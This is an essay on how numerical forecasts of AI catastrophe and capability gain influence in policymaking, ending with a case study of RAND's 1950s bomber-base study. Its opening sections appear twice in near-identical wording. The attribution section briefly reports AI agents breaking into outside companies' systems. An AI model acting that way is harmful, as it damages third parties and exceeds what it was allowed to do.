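# How quantitative forecasts of AI risk gain influence in policymaking

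## Kinds of forecast and what counts as influence

A quantitative forecast of AI risk is a numerical estimate of what AI may do or the harm it may cause. It can be the probability that AI wipes out humanity, the year by which machines will match people at most work, a growth rate, or the amount of money criminals will extort with AI's help. Academics, think tanks, forecasting platforms and AI companies publish these forecasts, and many hope governments will act on them.

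Governments have long taken numerical advice on subjects such as weapons and epidemics. The worst event forecast for AI has never happened, so nobody can estimate its probability by counting past cases, as an insurer can with house fires. Any stated chance of an AI catastrophe is therefore a subjective probability, a number that expresses how confident a person is. A person is well calibrated if events they give a 70% chance happen about 70% of the time. Checking this takes many forecasts with known outcomes, so nobody can check a person's calibration on AI catastrophes.

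A quantitative forecast has influence, in the strict sense, only if a decision would have been different without it. An official may instead ignore the forecast or quote it to defend an existing plan.

### Four kinds of number

Catastrophe probabilities, often called p(doom) in the field, are people's own estimates, either given in surveys or volunteered. In 2023 the research group AI Impacts asked AI researchers how likely it was that AI would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". Kauk (2026) reports in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* that 1,321 researchers answered, with a median of 5% and a very wide range. In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at the AI company Anthropic, wrote that AI could kill all humans and that he put the chance above 10% within the next decade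 (Reuters, *More U.S. lawmakers seek new AI rules after Anthropic researchers warn*, 2026).

Unlike Hubinger's figure, the survey question has no deadline, and that makes a large difference. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) treats catastrophe as a hazard, the chance per month that it happens given that it has not happened yet. A hazard of 0.01 a month adds up to 0.12 over a year, which gives a probability of 1 − e^(−0.12), about 11%. Over ten years, the same hazard gives a probability of about 70%. Conversely, a 10% probability over a decade corresponds to a constant hazard of roughly 0.0009 a month. An official therefore can't learn much from a 10% forecast without knowing the period it covers.

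The source of the figure also matters. *The problem with P(doom)* (Harford, 2026) quotes Geoffrey Hinton, the Nobel laureate and pioneer of neural networks, as calling 10% "not unreasonable" and adding that "nobody really knows how to give a sensible estimate". When Kauk put the AI Impacts question to 241 language models, their median answer was also 10%, and 18% of their explanations referred to surveys, experts or forecasters. Kauk thinks the models were probably repeating published estimates. An official who hears 10% from a scientist, a newspaper and a chatbot may therefore be hearing the same opinion repeated.

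A dated capability forecast estimates when AI systems will be able to do something, or how likely they are to be able to do it by a given date. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), written for the research organisation RAND, reviews several ways of making these forecasts. One is to ask researchers. Another is to collect predictions from a large crowd on a platform such as Metaculus, which specifies in advance what would settle the question and later scores the predictions against the result. A third is to estimate how much computation a human-level system would need and project when developers will be able to afford it. The median Metaculus date for artificial general intelligence, roughly a system as capable as people across most fields, moved from about 2070 in 2020 to about 2033 in early 2026, though the platform's criteria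 are easier to meet than many definitions of the term. Wording can move a date by decades. Researchers surveyed in 2023 gave a median of 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labour.

Extrapolated measurements are forecasts that analysts make by fitting a trend to several years of observations and extending it. Sarma and colleagues report that the computation used to train leading models has grown between fourfold and sixfold a year since 2010. Three more years of growth would multiply it by 64 at the lower rate and by 216 at the higher, so a modest disagreement about the growth rate becomes a roughly threefold disagreement about the result. The evaluation group METR also extrapolates its time horizon, which is the length of task that a model completes at a stated success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human.

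To model a risk, an analyst describes how harm could come about, divides that chain of events into steps and estimates a number for each. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) defines risk as how often someone starts the chain of events, multiplied by the probability that it runs to its end and by the harm if it does. Nuclear engineers have long used similar methods. US aviation regulators require that failures which would prevent safe flight and landing occur less than once in a billion flight hours, and the hope is that AI regulators could one day set similar limits.

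The current example is cybercrime. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) presents nine models of AI-assisted attacks, including phishing, ransomware and espionage. Each model includes the number of attackers, their attempts per year, the chance of success at each stage of the attack, and the damage. Multiplying the chances for each stage gives the chance that the whole attack succeeds. If an attack has five stages and the attacker has an 80% chance at each, given success at the earlier ones, the whole attack succeeds about 33% of the time. If AI raises the chance at each stage to 90%, the figure is 59%. Small improvements at every stage can therefore increase the overall chance of success more than a large improvement at one stage.

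For one ransomware model, nine security experts estimated how much AI would change the model's inputs, discussed their differences and estimated again. For the other models, language models made the estimates instead. A Monte Carlo simulation then drew random combinations of these uncertain inputs to produce a distribution of yearly losses in dollars. In seven of the nine models, the expected loss was higher with the AI of 2025 than without it. But for the ransomware model, the human experts' estimates implied a far larger increase than the language models' did, in places more than ten times as large. Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact numbers for decisions yet.

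The more directly a number bears on harm, the harder it is to check. Anyone with the data can verify a growth rate in computation, and Sarma and colleagues rate compute trends as a robust signal and specific dates for general intelligence as a weak one. But a growth rate doesn't measure deaths or damage, so using it to justify a law requires assumptions about what the extra computation will do and who will misuse it. A catastrophe probability omits these assumptions or leaves them implicit in one person's judgment.

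### From notice to a changed decision

A forecast can affect a government in five ways, which writers on the subject easily confuse. The weakest effect is that people notice the forecast. The day after Hubinger's post, Scribner (2026) reported in the Axios article *Here's how AI could kill us all* that questions about p(doom) were rising. Being noticed may be all a forecaster wants. Harford lists small talk, attention and reputation among the common uses of prediction, and none of these requires changing a decision.

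A forecast has more influence when it puts an issue on the agenda, so that a body with some power sets aside time for it. In the week of Hubinger's post, Representative Anna Paulina Luna called on the Speaker of the House to convene a special session on AI, which was only an attempt to get the issue onto the agenda. New York's City Council went further and held a hearing in October 2026. Dugan reports in *NYC Lawmakers Grill AI Executives and Former Employees as City Weighs Guardrails* that the witnesses included Jacob Coxon, whose resignation from Anthropic and accompanying warning had prompted Hubinger's post.

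Forecasts can also shape which options policymakers consider sensible. Sarma and colleagues describe policy exercises from 2024 in which participants' recommendations varied dramatically with how they defined general intelligence and how much time they thought they had. For example, a minister who expects to have only two years may see no point in commissioning research or training inspectors, though both would seem sensible with ten.

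Another effect is citation, where an official document gives the forecast as a reason. *Powerful Predictions*, a blog survey of forecasting groups, found work by the research institute Epoch AI cited in a British discussion paper for the 2023 AI Safety Summit, the European Union's published answers on general-purpose AI models, and a Dutch government paper on generative AI. The post adds that Epoch's research "may have informed" the amount of training computation at which EU law imposes extra duties. That would be an example of the fifth effect, a changed decision, but the evidence in the post shows only that it is possible.

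These effects need not come in order. A civil servant can cite a forecast in a footnote after the minister has made up her mind, and a forecast that did change her mind can be left out of the final text because a colleague thought it would invite ridicule. Citation counts will therefore overstate the influence of some forecasts and understate that of others.

### The problem of attribution

To show that a forecast changed a decision, one has to establish what the official would have decided without it, and no record contains that. Records usually show only the order of events. The headline of the Reuters report is a typical example: lawmakers seek rules after researchers warn.

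By then, AI agents had broken into outside companies' systems, and safety researchers had left their employers over the technology's risks. Reuters mentions both alongside the warnings. A senator who called for action that week might have been moved by the 10% figure, by the break-ins, or by an employee's resignation, which would have been alarming even without a number. Without the senator's papers, any guess about which it was would be worth little.

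## Kinds of forecast and what counts as influence

A quantitative forecast of AI risk is a numerical estimate of what AI may do or what harm it may cause. It can be the probability that AI wipes out humanity, the year by which machines will match people at most work, a growth rate, or the amount of money criminals will extort with AI's help. Academics, think tanks, forecasting platforms and AI companies publish these forecasts, and many of them hope governments will act on them.

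Governments have long taken numerical advice on subjects such as weapons and epidemics. But an AI catastrophe has never happened, so nobody can estimate its probability by counting past cases, as an insurer does with house fires. Any stated chance of one is a subjective probability, a number that expresses how confident a person is. Nobody can check that person's calibration on the question either, because checking whether events given a 70% chance happen about 70% of the time requires many forecasts with known outcomes.

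An official may ignore a quantitative forecast or cite it to defend an existing plan. In the strict sense, a forecast influences a decision only if the decision would have been different without it.

### Four kinds of number

Catastrophe probabilities, which people in the field often call p(doom), come from asking people or from individuals who volunteer figures. In 2023 the research group AI Impacts asked AI researchers how likely it was that AI would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (Kauk, 2026) reports that 1,321 of them answered and that the median was 5%, though the answers ranged very widely. *More U.S. lawmakers seek new AI rules after Anthropic researchers warn* (Reuters, 2026) reports that in September 2026 Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher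 at the AI company Anthropic, wrote that he put the chance of AI killing all humans within the next decade above 10%.

Unlike the survey question, Hubinger's figure has a deadline. This makes a large difference, because an official can learn little from a probability of 10% without knowing the period it covers. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) treats catastrophe as a hazard, the chance per month that it happens given that it has not happened yet. A constant hazard of 0.01 a month adds up to 0.12 over a year, which gives a probability of 1 − e^(−0.12), or about 11%. Over ten years, the same hazard gives a probability of about 70%. A 10% probability over a decade corresponds to a constant hazard of roughly 0.0009 a month.

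Where the figure came from also matters. *The problem with P(doom)* (Harford, 2026) quotes Geoffrey Hinton, the Nobel laureate and neural network pioneer, who called 10% "not unreasonable" but added that "nobody really knows how to give a sensible estimate". When Kauk put the AI Impacts question to 241 language models, their median answer was also 10%, and 18% of their explanations referred to surveys, experts or forecasters. Kauk thinks the models were probably repeating published estimates. An official who hears 10% from a scientist, a newspaper and a chatbot may therefore be hearing the same estimate each time, rather than three independent ones.

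A dated capability forecast predicts when AI systems will be able to do something, or gives the probability that they will by a given date. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), written for the research organisation RAND, reviews several ways of making these forecasts. Some forecasters survey researchers, some collect predictions from a large crowd on a platform such as Metaculus, which must first specify exactly what would settle the question, and others estimate how much computation a human-level system would need and project when it will be available. The median Metaculus date for artificial general intelligence, roughly a system as capable as people across most fields, moved from about 2070 in 2020 to about 2033 in early 2026, though the platform's criteria are easier to meet than many definitions of the term. Wording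 can move a date by decades. Researchers who answered the 2023 survey gave a median of 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task, and 2116 for the full automation of labour.

Extrapolated measurements are forecasts that analysts make by recording a quantity over several years, fitting a trend and extending it. Sarma and colleagues report that the computation used to train leading models has grown four- to sixfold a year since 2010. Three more years at those rates would multiply it by 64 or by 216, so a modest disagreement about the growth rate becomes a roughly threefold disagreement about the result. The evaluation group METR similarly extrapolates its time horizon, the length of task that a model completes at a stated success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human.

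To model a risk, an analyst describes how harm could come about, breaks that sequence into steps and puts a number on each. In *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025) define risk as how often the chain of events begins, times the probability that it runs to its end, times the harm if it does. Nuclear engineers have long used similar methods. In aviation, US regulators require that failures which would prevent safe flight and landing occur less than once in a billion flight hours, and Murray and colleagues hope that AI regulators will be able to set similar limits.

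In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) use cybercrime as their worked example. They built nine models of AI-assisted attacks, including phishing, ransomware and espionage. Each model contains the number of attackers, their attempts per year, the chance of success at each stage of the attack, and the damage. The chances at each stage are multiplied together, so a little help at every stage adds up. If an attack has five stages and the attacker has an 80% chance at each one, assuming the earlier stages succeeded, the whole attack works about 33% of the time. If the chance at each stage rises to 90%, the attack works about 59% of the time.

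For one ransomware model, nine security experts estimated how much AI would change the model's inputs, discussed their differences and estimated again. For the rest, language models provided the estimates in place of experts. A Monte Carlo simulation then drew random combinations of these uncertain inputs to produce a distribution of yearly losses in dollars. In seven of the nine models, the expected loss was higher with the AI of 2025 than without it. But where Murray and colleagues could compare the two groups, the experts' estimates implied a far larger increase than the language models' did, in places more than ten times as large. Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact numbers for decisions yet.

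Numbers that bear more directly on harm tend to be harder to check. Anyone with the data can verify a growth rate in computation, and Sarma and colleagues rate compute trends as a robust signal and specific dates for general intelligence as a weak one. But a growth rate does not measure deaths or financial damage, so using it to justify a law requires assumptions about what the extra computation will do and who will misuse it. A catastrophe probability omits those assumptions or leaves them implicit in one person's judgment.

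### From notice to a changed decision

A forecast can have five effects on a government, which are easily confused. The weakest is that people notice it. In *Here's how AI could kill us all*, published by the news site Axios on 9 September 2026, Scribner (2026) reported that questions about p(doom) were rising after the warning from Anthropic's researchers. A forecaster may want only to be noticed. Harford lists small talk, attention and reputation among the common uses of prediction, and none of these requires the forecast to change a decision.

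A forecast has more influence when it puts an issue on the agenda, so that a body with some power sets aside time for it. In the week of Hubinger's post, Representative Anna Paulina Luna called on the Speaker of the House to convene a special session on AI, but this was only an attempt to get AI onto the agenda. New York's City Council held a hearing in October. Dugan reports in *NYC Lawmakers Grill AI Executives and Former Employees as City Weighs Guardrails* that the witnesses included Jacob Coxon, the former Anthropic researcher. Coxon had said when he resigned that the people building AI believe it could kill everyone, and Hubinger called that statement correct.

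Forecasts can also frame the options by settling which choices look sensible. Sarma and colleagues describe policy exercises from 2024 in which participants' recommendations varied dramatically with how they defined general intelligence and how much time they thought they had. A minister who expects general intelligence in ten years can commission research and train inspectors, but may see no point in either if the forecast is two years.

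A forecast can also be cited, meaning that an official document gives it as a reason or a source. *Powerful Predictions*, a blog survey of forecasting groups, found three documents that refer to work by the research institute Epoch AI: a British discussion paper for the 2023 AI Safety Summit, the European Union's published answers on general-purpose AI models, and a Dutch government paper on generative AI. The post adds that Epoch's research "may have informed" the amount of training computation at which EU law presumes a systemic risk. That would be the fifth effect, a changed decision, but the post's evidence shows only that it is possible.

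These effects need not come in order. A civil servant can cite a forecast in a footnote after the minister has made up her mind, and a forecast that did change her mind can be cut from the final text because a colleague thought it would invite ridicule. A count of citations will therefore include some forecasts that didn't affect the decision and miss some that did.

### The problem of attribution

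To show that a forecast changed a decision, one has to say what the official would have decided without it, and no archive contains that. The record usually shows only that one event followed another, as in the headline of the Reuters report, where lawmakers seek rules after researchers warn.

By then, AI agents had also hacked into outside systems, and safety researchers had quit their companies over the technology's risks. Reuters mentions both alongside the warnings. The 10% figure might have moved a senator who called for action that week, but so might the break-ins or the resignations, which would have been alarming even with no number attached. Without the senator's papers, nobody can tell how much each contributed.

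The official may also have wanted the policy beforehand. At the New York hearing, the Council's Speaker, Julie Menin, asked AI executives how they would "quantify the risk imposed by AI in the worst-case catastrophic scenario". She had already said in her opening remarks that the idea of AI regulating itself "defies all reason", and the Council already had bills before it. An answer of 3% or 30% probably would not have changed her view of those bills much.

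Organised interests also press for policies, sometimes for their own reasons. TVW's *The AI Regulation Debate* (2026) reports sceptics' complaint that talk of doomsday could lead to rules that favour technology giants over smaller competitors. If a large company lobbies for such a rule while a forecaster recommends it because of the risk, either the lobbying or the forecaster's recommendation could explain why it passed.

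Some evidence of influence is stronger than the fact that a decision followed a forecast. The case is stronger if an official opposed a measure in writing and then supported it after receiving the forecast than if the official favoured it throughout. It is also stronger if the decision contains a date or an amount taken from the forecast, because rival explanations would not predict that detail. A comparison of two similar bodies, only one of which heard the number, would be better still, but such pairs are rare. Experimenters can create a similar comparison by giving the number to some officials at random, but these experiments measure questionnaire answers, not conduct in office.

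### The decision threshold

Even a forecast that an official believes may have no bearing on the choice at hand. Whether it does depends on the decision threshold, the probability above which a measure is worth its cost. Let p be the probability of the catastrophe if the government does not adopt the measure, L the loss it would cause, r the share of the risk that the measure removes, and C the measure's cost. The measure then prevents an expected loss of p × r × L. It pays when that amount exceeds C, which happens when p is above

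p* = C / (rL)

In an invented example, a catastrophe would cost $10 trillion, and a licensing scheme that costs $20 billion would remove 10% of the risk. The scheme is worth its cost if the probability of catastrophe is above 2%, which is $20 billion divided by $1 trillion (10% of the $10 trillion loss). A forecaster who puts the risk at 0.1% should advise against the scheme, since it would save an expected $1 billion, while one who puts it at 25% should advise for it, since it would save an expected $250 billion. If a reporting rule would remove the same 10% for $0.5 billion, the threshold falls to 0.05%. Both forecasters should then support the rule, so their 250-fold disagreement does not affect the decision.

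The table repeats the two invented measures and then lowers the share of risk that each removes.

| Cost | Share of risk removed | Threshold p* | Advice at 0.1% | Advice at 25% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $20 billion | 10% | 2% | Reject | Adopt |
| $0.5 billion | 10% | 0.05% | Adopt | Adopt |
| $20 billion | 1% | 20% | Reject | Adopt |
| $0.5 billion | 1% | 0.5% | Reject | Adopt |

At the New York hearing, Morgan Dwyer, OpenAI's head of policy development and operations, told Menin that she did not know the probability. She added that it made no difference whether it was 1%, 10% or 20%: "None of these levels is remotely acceptable." She would be right about the hypothetical reporting rule at 10% effectiveness, but wrong about the licensing scheme, whose threshold lies between 1% and 10%. Calling every level unacceptable also doesn't settle how much anyone should spend to lower the risk.

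The formula's most serious limit is that nobody knows r. If the measure works only a tenth as well as its sponsors believe, the cheap rule becomes controversial again, as the last two rows of the table show. At r = 0.1%, the threshold for the $20 billion scheme would be 200%, so no forecast could justify it. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) borrows a worked example from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, in which catastrophe has a 75% probability at full speed and about 40% under a regime where outside assessors estimate each company's risk and the government caps it. That implies an r of about 47%, but both probabilities are judgments about a scenario, so r is too. Sarma and colleagues suspect that officials have underused forecasts partly because knowing that an event has a 20% chance of happening gives them little idea whether a given action would change that chance.

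The value used for p should be the probability without the measure, over the same years in which the measure would have its effect. Coxon told the Council that loss of control was more likely than not "on the current path", which at least states a condition. A forecaster who assumes, without saying so, that governments will step in will give a lower number, and an official who takes that number as a reason to do nothing has misread it.

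The choice of L is a value judgement, because no market sets a price on the survival of humanity, and $10 trillion is an arbitrary figure for it. If L is $1,000 trillion, the threshold for the licensing scheme falls to 0.02%, and even the forecaster at 0.1% should favour it. If L grows without bound, every measure with any chance of helping passes, including measures that contradict one another. Sarma and colleagues make the same complaint about arguments from catastrophic tail risks, which can be used to justify almost any level of precautionary spending. They also point to costs that C tends to omit, such as research that nobody pursued because a rule discouraged it.

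Irreversibility is harder to include in the formula, which treats the decision as now or never, whereas a government can often wait a year and learn something. Waiting is a poor plan if nobody would survive the loss to use what was learned. But some rules are also difficult to undo once firms and agencies have adapted to them, so irreversibility does not always favour acting at once.

### What to ask of each case

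Five questions help assess a particular forecast's influence: what decision was open, who requested the number, who passed it on, who opposed it, and what changed. A forecast can affect only a decision that someone has yet to make. In New York, that decision concerned bills on whistleblower protection and a city-run "kill switch" for AI. Menin had asked for a probability herself, whereas most forecasters hope to reach officials who have not asked for one.

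It matters who relays a forecast because the number can change when it is repeated. On the programme that TVW describes, Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which warns against building superintelligent AI with current methods, put the median view in AI Impacts' survey at "something like a 10% chance" that AI kills everyone. Kauk gives the median for the general question as 5%. The survey worded its question about the risk in more than one way, which may explain the gap, but a viewer would not have known that there was more than one median.

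Opponents may dispute the probability, the cost, or whether the probability matters, and it helps to know which. Dwyer declined to give a number but agreed that the risk was unacceptable, so Menin had no figure to compare with a threshold. To see what a forecast changed, one can compare the text of a bill, a budget line or a date with the version that existed before the forecast arrived. The Council was still considering its bills on the day of the hearing.

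## The RAND study of bomber bases, 1951–1956

In May 1951 Charles Hitch, the head of economics at RAND, asked a newly hired consultant, Albert Wohlstetter, to consider a question from the US Air Force about how to base its nuclear bombers overseas. Wohlstetter's team eventually answered that the bombers should be based in the United States and use foreign bases mainly to refuel. Their work, known as the Base Study, is a good test of influence because the Air Force already had a written plan and its officers opposed the team's answer before they accepted it.

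### The plan and its rivals

Strategic Air Command (SAC) flew the bombers that would have carried atomic bombs to the Soviet Union. *Selection and Use of Strategic Air Bases* (Wohlstetter, Hoffman and colleagues, 1954), the study's final report, describes the force the Air Force planned for 1956. It would consist mostly of about 1,600 B-47 medium bombers, which could fly 1,750 nautical miles to a target and return without refuelling. In peacetime most of the force would use some 30 bases in the United States, but even the nearest of these was 3,300 nautical miles from Soviet industry. Almost all the medium bombers would therefore move to about 70 bases abroad once war began (82 by a fuller count in the report). Roughly half were operating bases, where bombers would stay between missions, and the rest were staging bases, where they would only stop on the way.

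Congress had already appropriated $3.5 billion for fiscal 1952 alone to build the planned bases at home and abroad, according to *Nuclear Heuristics* (Zarate and Sokolski, 2009), a collection of writings by Wohlstetter and his wife Roberta. The Air Force also intended to spend more than $3 billion on interceptors and anti-aircraft guns, mainly to defend the overseas bases.

Wohlstetter first thought the question was one of routine logistics. After a weekend's thought he saw that a base close to the Soviet Union would let American bombers strike sooner and more often, but would also let Soviet bombers strike the base. He later recalled that "in the abstract there was no way of resolving this". He and his colleagues, the economists Fred Hoffman and Henry Rowen and the aeronautical engineer Robert Lutz, used a map to measure four distances from each base: to the targets, to the best points for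 entering Soviet air defences, to sources of supply in the United States, and to the airfields from which the Soviet Union could attack. A move that shortened one distance often made another worse, so they estimated the combined effect on costs and losses.

They then compared four ways of using the same B-47s:

| System | Where the bombers operate in wartime | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Advanced overseas bases | Close to the Soviet Union | Second cheapest against a small Soviet attack, far costlier against a large one |
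| Intermediate overseas bases | Abroad, but farther back | The worst showing, with long flights and bombers still exposed |
| US bases, refuelling in the air | At home, with tanker aircraft | Safer on the ground, but tankers absorb most of the budget |
| US bases, refuelling on the ground | At home, with short stops abroad for fuel | Cheapest |

### How the result arises

Refuelling in the air could keep bombers at home, but each additional tanker extends a bomber's reach by less than the one before. If a B-47 system costs 100 at its unrefuelled radius of 1,750 nautical miles, Wohlstetter and colleagues put the cost with tankers at about 300 for a radius of 3,600 miles, 500 for 4,200 and 1,000 for 5,200. A refuelling base abroad, with a runway and fast pumps, added only about 15% to the three-year cost of a wing of bombers, excluding defences and expected damage. For attacks on Leningrad,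 RAND's *Campaign Time Pattern, Sortie Rate, and Base Location* gives the cost of each bomber as $17.2 million with its share of the refuelling base and $63.2 million, or 3.7 times as much, with its share of the tankers.

The main comparison covered a whole summer campaign to destroy 80% of a set of Soviet industrial targets. The campaign cost 3.2 times as much with air refuelling as with ground refuelling. Much of the difference came from the tankers, but geography also contributed. The short routes from the United States entered Soviet territory from the north, where the defenders could concentrate their fighters. Bombers that refuelled at bases around the Soviet border could arrive from several sides, often in darkness, which forced the defenders to spread out.

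These figures alone favored the bases abroad that the Air Force wanted. The case against keeping bombers there was their vulnerability to Soviet attack. Soviet light bombers could reach a third of the planned operating bases, and medium bombers could reach all of them. Five-sixths of the overseas bases were also within 100 miles of the sea, where radar coverage was poor. Bombers that stayed on such a base between missions would probably be there when an attack came. If they stopped only for fuel, they would spend just two or three hours on a base near enemy territory, and the Soviet Union would have to guess which of many bases was occupied.

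Bases in the United States were also vulnerable. Wohlstetter and colleagues estimated that a single mass strike with 120 bombs, without adequate warning, could destroy 75% to 85% of the medium bombers in the country. With adequate warning, crews could fly the aircraft away and losses would fall below 20%. SAC already had an evacuation plan, but many of its bases were too near the edge of the radar network for it to work. The team therefore recommended more radar and faster evacuation as well as the change of bases.

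The team also tried to fix the Air Force's plan by adding radar, interceptors, blast protection and more widely spaced parking to the overseas bases. These defences lowered the cost of each bomber that survived to fight by 35%. An officer who counted aircraft bought would still have called them a waste, because they raised the cost of each bomber bought by 30%. Together, these figures imply that the defences doubled the share of bombers that survived, since 1.30 divided by 0.65 is 2. To illustrate with invented survival rates, suppose that a budget buys 1,000 undefended bombers and 30% survive an attack, which leaves 300. With the defences, the same budget buys only 769 bombers, but if 60% survive, 461 are left.

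Even the repaired plan cost more than refuelling on the ground. Against a Soviet attack with 30 bombs, its cost fell between those of the two US-based systems, and against 120 bombs it cost as much as refuelling in the air. The ground-refuelled system was much less sensitive to the number of bombs, because its main protection was keeping the bombers away from the bases under attack. This was a considerable advantage because, as the team admitted, "we have no reliable knowledge of what Russian capabilities will be in 1956".

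The comparison didn't require anyone to estimate the probability of war. Operating a wing from overseas bases added more than 50% to its peacetime cost, compared with about 15% for a refuelling base, so the main change may well have saved money. If it did, no minimum probability of war was needed to justify it, and a general who thought war unlikely and one who expected it soon could both accept the new bases. The added radar did cost money, so the case for it still depended on the likelihood of an attack.

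### A fortiori analysis

The team also made its case harder to dispute by using a fortiori analysis, a comparison whose assumptions favour the plan the analyst opposes. Wohlstetter later explained that an analyst cannot remove uncertainty but can resolve it in that plan's favour. If the plan still comes out far behind, its supporters cannot blame the assumptions. He added that bureaucratic inertia often made this method possible, presumably because slow-changing organisations may keep a plan long after a much better one is available.

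*Selection and Use of Strategic Air Bases* contains several of these concessions. Wohlstetter and colleagues left out the bombers that would be lost or turn back during repeated air refuelling, although these losses might have made the longest missions impossible. They let the air-refuelled and overseas systems hold bombers in reserve, which made both cheaper, whereas Air Force doctrine was to send nearly every bomber that was ready. They also considered the strongest practical argument for bases near the enemy, that shorter trips allow more missions. Even if each bomber overseas flew twice as often as one at home, the home-based force destroyed targets faster for the same budget, because the overseas system had spent too much on supplies, defences and aircraft that would never leave the ground.

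This left critics with little to correct. Complaining that the team had ignored the dangers of refuelling in the air would have strengthened the team's case for refuelling on the ground. Arguing that it had overestimated the cost of air refuelling would have required a very large error, because even at half the estimate, air refuelling would have cost 160% as much as refuelling on the ground.

The method protects only against objections that the analyst has anticipated. Most of the team's campaigns targeted only Soviet industry. Wohlstetter and colleagues conceded that overseas operating bases had an advantage for interdiction, the bombing of an enemy's movements and supplies, because the timing of those attacks would have to change quickly, but said the Air Force could convert some refuelling bases to operating bases if needed. A commander mainly concerned with slowing a Soviet advance into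 Europe could reasonably have found that answer incomplete, however generous the assumptions about industrial bombing.

### The briefings and the decision

In a background note to a later report, RAND says the work began in the summer of 1951 to answer questions from the Air Staff at Air Force headquarters. It sped up in 1952 at the request of General Hoyt Vandenberg, the Air Force chief of staff. In March 1953 the team issued its main conclusion in a top-secret staff report, R-244-S. According to Zarate and Sokolski, many people in the Defense Department, the Air Force and Strategic Air Command resisted it at first, some reflexively.

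Wohlstetter and his colleagues then spent several months briefing audiences that included officers of the Air Staff, SAC and other commands. In a commentary in *Nuclear Heuristics*, Rowen recalls that Wohlstetter took great pains to learn what the decision-makers thought and chose his arguments accordingly. Wohlstetter travelled often to Washington and to SAC's headquarters in Omaha. The sessions were long, and Rowen says the analysts learned much from them, which must have helped them identify the objections that a fortiori assumptions had to meet.

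In the second half of 1953 a committee of the Air Staff evaluated the study favourably and presented its findings to the Air Force Council, which debated the study with Wohlstetter present. The Council endorsed the key elements of the proposed system, and Air Force Secretary Harold Talbott and General Thomas White, then vice chief of staff, approved the decision. A Council document headed "Vulnerability of the Strategic Striking Complex" is dated 2 November 1953. The 400-page final report, R-266, followed in April 1954, after officers had already acted on the shorter report and the briefings.

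Prasad and Schneider tell a more dramatic story in *When RAND Made Magic in Santa Monica*. In their account, General Curtis LeMay, who commanded SAC and had helped to found RAND, opposed the study because he feared losing control of the bombers to the rest of the Air Force. Wohlstetter went around him to Defense Secretary Charles Wilson and General Nathan Twining, who accepted all the recommendations. LeMay may well have had that motive, but the details of this account are unreliable. It describes Twining as chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, a post he took up only in 1957. It also says the study recommended dispersing bombers among several home bases, whereas Wohlstetter and colleagues found that operating them in small, scattered units tended to cost more than it saved. The slower route through a committee and the Council is more credible, and it led to the adoption of key elements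 of the recommendations rather than all of them.

### How much the study changed

Most accounts of the study come from people close to it. Rowen co-wrote the study, and *Nuclear Heuristics* is openly a tribute. Zarate's account of the Council's decision relies partly on an interview with Wohlstetter and on a case history by Edward Quade, a RAND colleague whom Wohlstetter thanks in the final report. In a 1968 letter to the historian Michael Howard, Wohlstetter argued that an unsound study could not have survived such close scrutiny by officers whose lives it affected. The study's survival is some evidence that it was sound, but the officers might have changed their plans without the study.

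The final report gives reasons to think that the Air Force might have changed its plans without the study. Wohlstetter and colleagues call the Air Force's plan the "formerly programmed" system, a phrase that Zarate says they adopted because the Air Force had by then accepted their advice. But they attribute the revisions to the growing Soviet stockpile of nuclear weapons, which the Air Force could see for itself. The heavy bombers were already due to fly from home and use foreign bases only for staging. Wohlstetter and colleagues stress that the existing programme contained many elements of their preferred system and was moving closer to it. They also say that earlier negotiations and construction had made the new system easier to carry out than the old one.

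This passage may be partly tact, since consultants can make an unwelcome conclusion easier to accept by telling the client that it was nearly there already. The passage still rules out the simplest version of the story, in which outsiders showed the Air Force a danger it had never considered. The change was also incomplete. As of April 1954, the Air Force appeared to be planning to operate only "some medium-bomber wings" from the United States.

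The evidence that the study mattered goes beyond the order of events. Officers opposed its conclusion before their own committee endorsed it, and the Council adopted the specific system that RAND had recommended. The study probably hastened the change and shaped it. It is much less certain that, without the study, the Air Force would have kept its medium bombers overseas as Soviet stockpiles grew.

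### The vulnerability study

Wohlstetter and Hoffman, who helped write the final report, had concluded before it appeared that its defences would not last. Their February paper, *Defending a Strategic Force After 1960* (Wohlstetter and Hoffman, 1954), warned RAND colleagues that measures for the 1950s would be "entirely ineffective" against intercontinental missiles. Evacuating the bombers required warning, and better radar near the targets might provide three minutes at most. Wohlstetter and Hoffman calculated that about 150 missiles could destroy more than 80% of SAC's bombers.

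They proposed underground shelters, which would exploit the missiles' poor accuracy. The usual formula for the chance that one warhead destroys a small target is

P = 1 − 0.5^((R/CEP)²)

R is the distance within which the explosion destroys the target, and CEP is the distance from the aiming point within which half the warheads land. For an unprotected bomber and a 500-kiloton warhead, R was about 17,400 feet. The expected CEP was three nautical miles, or about 18,200 feet, so a warhead had a nearly 50% chance of destroying the bomber. A shelter that could withstand 55 pounds per square inch of blast pressure reduced R to 3,600 feet and the chance to less than 3%. The chance fell by much more than R did because it depends on the square of R/CEP. Each shelter would cost about $567,000, far less than the bombers it could be expected to save if the missile threat was real.

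Wohlstetter and Hoffman called this a first and "somewhat primitive" look. With Rowen, they developed it into a second major report, *Protecting U.S. Power to Strike Back in the 1950s and 1960s* (R-290), finished in September 1956. They found that SAC would get little warning of an attack and needed hours or days to respond, that its aircraft and command posts were too concentrated, and that its communications might not survive. They listed more than 50 remedies. They also cautioned that a vulnerable force did not mean an attack was imminent, because that depended on Soviet intentions, for which they gave no probability.

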